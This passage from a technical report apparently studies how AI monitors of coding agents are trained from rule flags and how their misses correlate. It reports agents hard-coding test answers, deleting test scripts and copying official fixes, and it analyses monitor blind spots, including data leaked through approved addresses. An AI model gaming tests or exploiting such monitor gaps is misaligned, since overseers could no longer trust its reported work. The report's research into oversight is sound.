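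The students copied some of their teachers' errors. If a teacher is right 70% of the time, a perfect student would agree with it in 70% of cases, so any agreement above the teacher's accuracy must include shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues consistently found this excess agreement in ordinary training. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they were better able to fit the teacher's labels.

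Adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they conflict with the teacher's labels, substantially reduced the copying. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, the median gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This method depends on the student being right when it disagrees. In the disagreement set, it would strengthen the monitor's verdict of "benign" on all 1,030 sessions, which is correct for 970 of them but wrong for the 60 that are most important to catch.

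These results may not apply to a simple rule. Burns and colleagues warn that a strong model can learn to imitate errors that are systematic and easy to learn. They also note that their strong models may have had no existing way to represent a weak model's mistakes, which would make those mistakes harder to imitate than people's mistakes will be for future models. An edit to a test file is very easy to represent, so the rule's errors are much easier to copy than the scattered mistakes of a small neural network.

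### Stopping before the errors take hold

Co-teaching relies on networks learning correct labels before wrong ones, and students of weak teachers tend to do the same. On the chatbot task, the accuracy of students much stronger than their teachers often peaked and began to fall before they had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels gave only about a third of that improvement.

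Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern with rules, and it depended on how much text the model was pretrained on. A version of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on 100 billion words predicted the true labels better than the rules' labels early in training, before it learned the rules' errors. Versions pretrained on ten million words or fewer fitted the rules' labels faster from the start. Pretraining seems to make a model learn general patterns in language more readily than shallow ones, which is encouraging for monitors built on today's much larger models.

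*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses early stopping in a simplified neural network. Early in training, the student learns the parts of the teacher's labels that are no more complex than the true answer, while the more complex parts barely change it. In this account, early stopping works because the teacher's errors are more complex than the truth. The order is probably reversed for the test-file rule, since "the agent edited a test file" is a simpler pattern than "the agent tampered with the standard of success". Stopping early could then produce a monitor that has learned to flag test-file edits but has not learned to recognise tampering with the standard of success.

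### Correcting the rule and going beyond it

A student can outperform a rule in two ways, which Lang and colleagues call *pseudolabel correction* and *coverage expansion*. Correction means the student is right about cases the rule labelled wrongly, and expansion means it does well on cases the rule did not label. For a monitor, correction would mean fewer false alarms among the sessions the rule flags, and expansion would mean catching misbehaviour the rule misses.

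They measured both on film reviews, using their "incredible" and "horrible" rule and the classifier built on SentenceBERT. The student's figures are the worst from five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error rate, where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error rate on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error rate where the rule gave no label | 16% | 29% |
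| Measured expansion, *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Theoretical limit on the student's error, where the rule gave a label | 5% | 37% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It showed coverage expansion for both classes, meaning that on reviews the rule didn't cover, its error rate was below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

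The theory explains the difference through neighbours, the texts that a student tends to treat alike. Take any sizeable group of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right. Its neighbours must make up at least *c* times as large a share of the mislabelled reviews. If α is the rule's error rate for a class, and the student always gives neighbours the same label, then

student's error rate ≤ student's rate of disagreement with the rule + α × (1 − 1.5*c*).

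When *c* is above two thirds, the last term is negative, and the student can be more accurate than the rule. On positive reviews *c* was only 0.50 and the student disagreed with the rule on 29% of cases, so the limit is 0.29 + 0.33 × 0.25, or about 37%, which is worse than the rule's own 33%. (For negative reviews, the table gives a tighter version of the limit.)

An operator could apply the idea informally by checking whether a legitimate test update that the rule wrongly flags has close neighbours that the rule correctly passes. These might include updates to documentation or configuration files that a user requested. A monitor that relies on who requested a change would treat these updates and the test update alike, so it would tend not to learn the rule's wrong label, unlike a monitor that relies on file names.

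### Which errors the student inherits

Recent theory offers several other reasons why a student might not copy its teacher. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing accounts assume that the student can represent more than the teacher, that its training penalises complexity more heavily or differently, or that it stops early. The paper also studies the number of examples the teacher labels as a further factor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a family of results with the form

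student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where the *misfit* is how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's labels and ε is a remainder. Such results can be hard to apply, because they often do not guarantee that ordinary training will find a good student, as *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) points out.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple kind of student, a linear model trained to minimise squared error. They divide the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. In the basic case,

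student's error = representable part of the teacher's error + *A*,

where *A* is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. Training on the teacher's labels therefore improves on the teacher only if the part that the student cannot represent is larger than *A*. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

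By this account, a weak rule whose mistakes look like noise to the monitor could be a better teacher than a more accurate rule with one simple, systematic flaw. Any monitor that reads the whole transcript can represent "the agent edited a test file", so it can learn all the errors of the test-file rule. The network-log rule has an advantage here, as it did in co-training, because the monitor does not read the network log.

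Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot always show whether a teacher will help. They describe two situations with the same inputs and the same predictions from every teacher. Training on one particular teacher's labels produces a student that is better than the teacher in one situation and worse in the other. Distinguishing the two situations requires correct labels, though a small number may be enough. The number needed to choose among teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how they differ, not on how complex the student is. These results do not cover full fine-tuning of a language model, which is not linear, but they are a strong reason to review some sessions before training on a rule's flags.

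### Training a monitor on easy cases

The most direct evidence about AI monitors comes from AutoMonitor-Bench. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned monitors on misbehaviour that is easy to construct and tested them on kinds that are harder to detect. The training data contained safety violations, such as insecure code and harmful answers, as well as answers swayed by a misleading hint, such as a user's confident but wrong suggestion. To test whether training carried over, they held out *specification gaming*, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task, for example by tampering with tests.

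The monitor was a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Training it only on insecure code reduced its miss rate on insecure code from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate on specification gaming in coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. Training on all 153,581 examples also raised that rate, to 70%. These monitors seem to have copied the scope of their training data, because they missed more of the problems that the data did not include.

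However, miss rates alone can be misleading, because a monitor may miss more bad examples just because it flags fewer examples overall. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model and reported both misses and false alarms. Every bad example in their test has a benign counterpart that answers the same request. The table gives some of their results for specification gaming in coding tasks.

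| Training data | Bad cases caught | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 47% |
| Insecure code | 10% | 1% |
| Answers swayed by hints | 85% | 79% |
| Harmful answers | 56% | 19% |

Before training, this monitor could barely tell specification gaming from honest work. It flagged much less after training on insecure code and much more after training on swayed answers, but neither made it better at distinguishing gaming from honest work. The steep rise in its miss rate after training on insecure code therefore came mostly from a higher threshold for flagging, rather than from a loss of skill.

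After training on harmful answers, by contrast, the monitor caught almost as many bad cases as before and raised less than half as many false alarms, which is a real improvement on a kind of misbehaviour it had not trained on. This suggests that training can carry over, although Yang and colleagues emphasise how poorly it did so in general, and the other rows support this. The results also suggest that resemblance is a poor guide to when training will carry over, since insecure code seems closer to cheating on a coding task than a harmful answer does, yet training on it helped much less. All the training used one fixed random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

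The test is also partly artificial, because the researchers elicited specification gaming by adding pressures or flawed incentives to existing tasks, such as telling the model that nobody would check its references. Naturally occurring cases may look different. Two reviewers had to agree that each response was gaming, which makes the labels more trustworthy.

### Masking the trigger and adding counterexamples

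Masking the trigger is a useful test even where it is a poor way to train. Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words, such as "football" and "announcer", from the Twitter data and retrained their classifier. Its F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they instead removed the 17 words that the dataset's creators had searched for, it fell to 76.3. Less than 1% of the vocabulary accounted for a noticeable part of the score. They did not test whether the masked classifier did better on other data, so the results are evidence that the classifier relied on those words, but not that masking them fixes the problem.

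They recommend adding examples that contain the trigger without the misbehaviour. Randomly chosen tweets about football would work, because very few of them are sexist. An operator could not add sessions with test edits in the same way, because 23% of the sessions that the rule flags are bad, so someone has to review them first. The reviewed disagreement set already supplies these counterexamples. Two findings give reasonable evidence that they work. Zhu and colleagues found that labels which contradict the rules do the most to remove bias, and the Norwegian bank's model ranked flagged transactions much worse when it trained without dismissed alerts.

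Counterexamples of this kind teach the monitor that a test edit is not always bad, but they don't teach it that cheating can occur without one. To teach that, the training data must include bad sessions that don't trigger the rule, such as the 560 that only the monitor flagged. An operator could also construct pairs by taking a session in which an agent weakened a test and writing a version in which the agent leaves the test alone but writes code that recognises the test's inputs. AutoMonitor-Bench uses pairs of bad and benign responses for testing, but Yang and colleagues did not require pairs in the training data, so their results don't show whether training on pairs would help.

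### Withholding one rule

An operator with several rules can test whether a monitor has learned a concept or only a collection of triggers. The operator leaves one rule's cases out of training, retrains the monitor on the others, and checks whether it has become better at catching what the withheld rule catches. For example, the operator could train on one of Kezendirane's two tricks for inflating a score and test on the other.

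It is better to test the retrained monitor on all the confirmed bad sessions that the withheld rule flags. Using only the ones the original monitor missed would exaggerate the improvement, because the original caught none of those by definition, and any change to it, even a random one, could only raise the number. If the withheld rule performed like the one in the running example, it would flag 300 confirmed bad sessions, of which the original monitor caught 240. If a retrained monitor caught 255, recall would rise from 80% to 85%. The margin of error on each figure is about 4.5 percentage points, but comparing both versions on the same sessions makes smaller differences detectable.

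The operator should also set the thresholds of the old and new versions so that both flag the same share of benign sessions, because AutoMonitor-Bench shows how easily training can shift a monitor's threshold. The benign sessions should include some that the withheld rule wrongly flags.

The withheld rule must also look for a different kind of conduct from the rules used in training. If one rule detects edits to test files and another detects deleted test files, a monitor could pass the test by learning to react to anything involving test files. The training data should also exclude every session that the withheld rule flags, even if another rule flags it too, so that the monitor doesn't see examples of the conduct being tested. Even a well-designed test covers only misbehaviour that some rule can detect. A monitor could pass it and still miss conduct that nobody can describe as a fixed pattern.

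## Why some cases are missed by both

The running example assumes that the two checks miss bad sessions independently, which is why the rule catches 60 of the monitor's 200 misses. The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how far their misses depart from independence. It is the correlation coefficient between the events "the monitor misses" and "the rule misses", taken over bad sessions only. The misses are independent when ρ is zero. They coincide more often than independence predicts when ρ is positive, and less often when it is negative.

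### A formula for shared misses

Let *p*₁ be the monitor's miss rate and *p*₂ the rule's. Then

share of bad sessions that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the chance that both checks would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the effect of correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation as the covariance of the two events divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the chance that both checks miss minus *p*₁*p*₂, and the square roots are the standard deviations.

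Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same formula for two language models that both accept a false claim. They also give its limits:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ share that both miss ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

The number of sessions that both checks miss cannot exceed the number that the better check misses. If their miss rates add up to more than 100%, the checks must miss some of the same sessions.

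In the running example, *p*₁ is 0.2 and *p*₂ is 0.7, so the share that both miss is 0.14 + 0.183ρ. That share must be between 0 and 0.2, so ρ must be between about −0.76 and 0.33.

| Error correlation ρ | Shared misses | Monitor's misses that the rule flags | Share of the disagreement set that is bad | Bad sessions caught by either check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 103 | 97 | 9% | 897 |
| 0 | 140 | 60 | 6% | 860 |
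| 0.1 | 158 | 42 | 4% | 842 |
| 0.2 | 177 | 23 | 2% | 823 |
| 0.33 (maximum) | 200 | 0 | 0% | 800 |

Even a small correlation makes the loop much less effective. At ρ = 0.2, the rule exposes only 23 of the monitor's misses instead of 60. The disagreement set still has about 970 false alarms, so reviewers would have to judge about 43 sessions to find each bad one, up from 17.

Independence also gives little protection against shared misses. At ρ = 0 there are still 140, more than twice the number of misses the rule exposes, because the rule misses 70% of cases. Raising the rule's recall from 30% to 40% would remove 20 of these shared misses, slightly more than reducing ρ from 0.1 to zero would.

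The checks can also share a complete blind spot even when the correlation between their misses is low. Suppose neither check can flag 20 of the bad sessions, in which agents use an unfamiliar trick, and their misses among the other 980 are independent. With the same overall miss rates, the checks would share 145 misses and ρ would be only 0.03. An operator who measured that correlation would reasonably call the checks almost independent, yet none of those 20 sessions could enter the disagreement set. If the blind spot covered 100 sessions, ρ would rise to about 0.15.

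### Why separate work does not produce separate errors

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s because of *N-version programming*. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. Its cost mostly limited the method to safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models can write the extra versions cheaply.

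The hope was that teams who worked independently would produce programs that failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that this doesn't follow. They imagine drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a given task. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that such a program fails on input *x*, which is a measure of how hard that input is. Two programs drawn independently both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs,

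P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The squared average is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. When difficulty varies, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. The difference is small because the two conditions are similar. It can be much larger when a few inputs contain nearly all the difficulty. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of inputs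 never cause a failure and most of the rest are quite hard. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034%. They actually fail together on 0.37%, which is over a hundred times higher.

Misbehaviour probably also varies in how hard it is to detect. Deleting a failing test and subtly weakening it are both cheating, but many kinds of check are more likely to catch the deletion.

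### When different methods find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. That is a poor description of a rule and a language model. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each development method have its own difficulty function. For methods A and B,

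P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 bad sessions are blatant and half are subtle, and that the monitor misses 5% of the blatant ones and 35% of the subtle ones. The table compares two rules, each with an overall miss rate of 70%. Within each half, each rule's misses are independent of the monitor's.

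| | Monitor's miss rate | Rule that is better on blatant cases | Rule that is better on subtle cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 blatant sessions | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 500 subtle sessions | 35% | 90% | 50% |
| All 1,000 | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Shared misses | | 170 | 110 |
| ρ | | 0.16 | −0.16 |

The two rules have the same recall, but one exposes 30 of the monitor's misses and the other exposes 90. An operator who picks rules for the loop by recall alone could therefore choose the one that exposes fewer misses.

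Negative correlation is possible in practice but hard to count on. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the negative case was rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against choosing a second method only because it is different. If the second method is much less reliable, a program built with each method can fail together more often than two programs built with the better one.

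### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California received the same specification for the part of an anti-missile system that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

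Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 inputs with joint failures if the programs had failed independently, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected.

Shared backgrounds don't explain this well, because all the common faults found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson also found no flaw in the specification that would explain them. The programmers had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle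 of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This second mistake caused one program to fail on 37 inputs and another to fail on 231, including all 37. By the formula above, the correlation between these failures is only about 0.4 despite the complete overlap, because the two failure rates are so different. The same formula limits ρ to 0.33 for the monitor and the rule.

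About half of the faults in the experiment occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that this may be because compilers and ordinary tests remove unusual mistakes more easily, leaving mostly common misconceptions. Monitors may have a similar problem. Developers correct the odd, accidental errors they notice, but the monitors still miss misbehaviour that nobody on the team has thought of.

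### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected to the result. Knight and Leveson quote their main arguments in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the programming process was casual, the problem was small, and the testing was inadequate. They conjectured that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted, and cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in which identical faults were rare.

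Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiment had counted faults and never tested whether failures were independent. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, even in unrelated parts of their code. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed it included one of the critics and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent. This is a strong reply to the claim that careless methods explain the result, although students wrote the programs in all of these experiments.

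A second program can still be useful. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on an average of 0.004%. This improvement was large, but much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues point out that it was also an average, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

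### Language models make the same mistakes

Developers now often use one language model to check another, and several studies have measured how much different models' errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

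These percentages measure how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. The measure would be 100% for any pair of monitors that only flag or pass, because two misses always match.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

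Goel and colleagues also found that overlapping errors limit what one model can learn from another. In 12 pairings of a weak teacher with a stronger student, the student improved more on tasks where their mistakes were less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, although it shrank to −0.35 after they adjusted for the gap in accuracy between teacher and student. They also looked at test cases that the teacher got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. Students trained on the teacher's labels got 42% of these right. A weak check can therefore teach a stronger model something new, but mostly where their errors differ.

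### Nine judges with two votes

Adding more models is an obvious response to correlated errors, but it helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with the formula

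effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation),

where *k* is the number of judges. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and at this correlation no number of additional judges could raise the total above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. These items matter most to an operator who flags a session if any monitor does, because they correspond to misses that every monitor shares.

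Kohli found that ambiguity in the items explained little of why the judges failed together. Kohli used disagreement among the annotators to measure difficulty. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty would have been right about 94% of the time. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between that figure and the panel's actual accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer measure. But annotator disagreement reflects only what people find difficult, and models may share difficulties that people don't have.

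*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of models to check labels for online shopping, reports almost the same average correlation, 0.36, among 21 combinations of model and prompt, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members.

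### Why different model families still share errors

If models from different families have less correlated errors, pairing them should reduce shared misses. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 models from five families judge whether claims in five data sets were true. They counted how often two models both accepted a false claim, which is like two monitors both passing a bad session.

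They measured each model's judgement by the probability it gave to answering "yes" and by a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise true claims from the model's internal activity. When both methods accepted the same share of claims, two models' answers both accepted 13.3% of false claims, while their probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes' errors were no less correlated (0.28 against 0.25 for the answers), so the improvement came almost entirely from better accuracy.

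The comparison between families gave a similar result. The table covers two kinds of probe, one that uses the average activity for true and false claims and one fitted by logistic regression.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, averages | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accept, averages | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic | 8.4% | 8.9% |

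Pairing models from different families clearly lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed the rate of shared errors. In the shared-miss formula, the correlation term accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so lowering the correlation by this much removes only about one percentage point. The mixed pairs, but not the same-family pairs, also included two less accurate models, each the only one from its family. Without these models, pairing different families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and not at all with the other.

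Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. An operator should test the specific pair of monitors it plans to use rather than assume that two companies' models will catch each other's errors. On average, disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the errors made by the more accurate probe in each pair.

### Shared errors that need no labels to detect

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing any correct answers. They ask each model about two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both is certainly wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and

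consistency floor ≤ share of false claims that both models accept.

In one illustration, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor on the rate of shared errors is 6%, while the real rate is 10%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's judgments are consistent with each other, so no check for contradictions can expose its error.

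In the experiments, the floor, or guaranteed minimum of shared errors, accounted for 30% to 78% of the actual shared errors, depending on the data set, with the answers adjusted for a tendency to say "yes". For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. A model trained to be consistent could have a floor near zero and still share many errors with another model. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers cannot give a higher floor without further assumptions.

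The method could be adapted to test a monitor and a rule on pairs of sessions where exactly one session is bad. For example, an agent might make the same test edit in both sessions, with the user's permission in one and against the user's instructions in the other. If the monitor and the rule both passed both sessions, they would both have missed the bad one. Someone would have to construct the pairs carefully, though, and the result would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to include.

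The floor shows that shared errors exist but does not identify all of them. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two probes had both accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on familiar data sets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Ranking the same claims with more accurate probes gave an AUC of 0.90 on the familiar data sets. This suggests that when two weak checks agree, using a stronger check is more useful than analyzing their agreement more closely.

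### Does a rule share a monitor's errors?

None of these experiments paired a rule with a language model, and their correlations do not carry over directly. Kohli's average of 0.39, for instance, exceeds the maximum that the error rates of the monitor and rule in the running example allow. Gorbett and colleagues adjust for this limit by dividing each correlation by the largest value that the two error rates permit. Their averages on this scale range from 0.34 to 0.48. With the same relative overlap, the monitor and rule in the running example would share 160 to 169 misses, leaving 31 to 40 bad sessions for retraining.

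There is good reason to expect less overlap than that. Language models learn from similar text and often have similar designs, while a rule has no training data. If question difficulty explains as little of the models' overlap as Kohli and Goel and colleagues found, most of it must come from something else the models share, which a rule may lack. A rule also applies the same test to every action in a long session, however convincing the agent's explanation is. A monitor might overlook one edit among hundreds of actions or accept a false excuse for it, but the rule would still flag the edit, giving the loop the kind of miss it needs.

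Rules may mainly catch misbehaviour that is already easy for a monitor to catch. A programmer can write a rule only for conduct that someone has thought of and that leaves a fixed pattern. Such conduct is likely to be well known, so a monitor has probably learned about it too, and it can detect a clear pattern in the transcript as well as the rule can. Misbehaviour that is wrong because of its intent or context is harder for both to detect, as with the copied fixes on SWE-bench. If the same team writes the rule and the monitor's instructions from one list of known problems, both are also likely to miss anything that isn't on the list.

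Two different kinds of check can still miss the same cases. Safety engineers often combine systems that work on different physical principles, such as two ways of measuring an aircraft's speed. Littlewood and colleagues argue that this reduces shared sensor failures but doesn't guarantee that design mistakes will be independent. They want positive evidence for any claim that failures have low correlation.

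The argument that rules catch easy cases seems stronger for the test-file rule. This rule looks for a familiar form of cheating in text that the monitor also reads, so it mainly helps when the monitor overlooks evidence or is easily misled. The network-log rule's misses are more likely to have a low or even negative correlation with the monitor's, because an agent can write a harmless-looking transcript while its machine sends data to an unapproved address. But both the rule and the monitor would miss an agent that leaked data through an approved address and described the transfer as routine.

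A second AI monitor may expose more of the first one's misses than a rule does, even if its errors are more correlated with the first one's. With a miss rate of 20% and Kohli's correlation of 0.39, it would leave 103 shared misses, compared with 140 for an independent rule. Its advantage would disappear only at a correlation of about 0.63, above the average of 0.53 that *SynthAVE* reports within model families. The second monitor would cost much more to run, and if it were like the first, it would flag 2% of benign sessions instead of the rule's 1%. But the rule's low recall may be the bigger problem for an operator who chose it mainly because it seemed independent.

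## How rules and AI judges err on the same material

Few studies have run a fixed rule and a language model on the same cases, and none appears to have measured how often both miss the same misbehaviour by an AI agent. The closest evidence comes from tests of coding agents and from programs that mark answers to mathematics problems. The mathematics work includes a small model trained on a rule's mistakes, which is the closest thing to a working version of training a monitor from its disagreements with rules.

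### Three checks on the same coding agents

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a setting that makes cheating easy. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, most of the tests with their expected answers, and a script that runs them. It could read or change any of these files. The researchers kept back 30% of the tests, up to a maximum of ten per problem. They ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all with 2025 models, and applied three kinds of check:

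- An *edit detector* flagged any change to the test files, including deletion. This is almost exactly the test-file rule.
- *Held-out tests* flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test.
- A *model judge* read the problem and the final code, then classified the solution as cheating, as a heuristic or as legitimate.

A heuristic solution passes many of the tests without solving the problem, for example by always returning zero for large inputs. Gabor and colleagues treat such solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as outright cheating.

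The edit detector caught none of the 12 cases of cheating that reviewers confirmed in Codex's and Claude Code's work, because neither agent ever touched the test files. Most of these cases involved writing expected answers into the code. The detector fired only on Gemini. Gabor and colleagues count six runs (five in an appendix) in which Gemini deleted the test script, apparently because it had learned to tidy up after running tests. Its solution was correct in all of them. In one other run, Gemini removed the script's time limit, which the researchers classed as cheating although the solution also passed the original script.

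With this rule, the loop would have collected several harmless deletions and one doubtful edit. The judge could not have learned to recognise either, because its input never included a record of the agent's actions.

The held-out tests flagged 14 of the 462 solutions. Seven were cheating, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual input. The check missed three other heuristic solutions from Claude, which passed every visible and held-out test because the tests for those problems covered the possible inputs poorly. It also missed cheating in some runs where Claude hard-coded the answers to only a few tests and failed other visible ones, because it grouped those solutions with honest failures.

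The judges made few errors. The table covers the 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code. The tests for nine of the 154 problems contained mistakes or rejected some valid answers, and the researchers call these nine ambiguous.

| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Misses, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
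| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The perfect scores on clear problems are less impressive than they look, because the published percentages imply that only four of the confirmed cases were on those problems. Every judge missed at least two cases on the ambiguous problems. Both of GPT-5's misses were on a problem with an incorrect test, where many of the other judges also erred. The judges did not receive the tests, so code that deliberately reproduced the incorrect answer could look like an honest mistake. Different models can therefore miss the same case because they all lack the same evidence.

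### The solutions that nobody reviewed

Reviewers examined the solutions that at least one check had flagged, 27 problems in all. They only spot-checked the rest, and Gabor and colleagues assume that solutions the judges marked as legitimate contained no cheating. Cheating that every check missed would therefore count as a correct pass for each check, so the "neither" cell in the four-way division of bad sessions is empty by assumption. The table shows how often a judge missed cheating that something else had caught, but not how often every check missed it.

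Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many illegitimate solutions could pass all the tests and also go undetected by the judges. This is plausible for short contest programs, where the judge can read all of the code, but less so for long sessions in large repositories. They note that ImpossibleBench, another benchmark of cheating by coding agents, found that model judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

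### Sending a rule's flags to a judge

Another arrangement uses a broad set of rules to pick out suspicious sessions and a model judge to review them. In *FrogNano*, Sordoni, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,499 sessions of a small coding agent working on real software bugs. The rules flagged 546 sessions, and the judge confirmed cheating in 31 of those (5.7%). In one confirmed case, the agent had downloaded the official fix for its bug from GitHub. A rule can detect that easily, because the web address contains the project's name and the number of the fix.

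The judge's instructions list the false alarms that the rules tend to raise. Many came from agents reading a project's history. Reading old changes is a normal part of debugging, but changes made after the bug report may reveal the answer. Others came from legitimate edits to tests. For example, the correct fix for one bug in a mathematics library made a function return a value instead of raising an error. An agent that changed the test to expect the new value was right to do so, but a rule that looks for weakened tests would flag the edit.

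The judge could tell these cases apart partly because it received the official fix for comparison, which a monitor of ordinary work would not have. It was also told that most candidates were false alarms and that a wrong accusation was worse than an abstention, so it may have dismissed some real cheating. The judge did not review the other 1,953 sessions, so any cheating that the rules missed went uncounted.

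### Rules and models that mark mathematics

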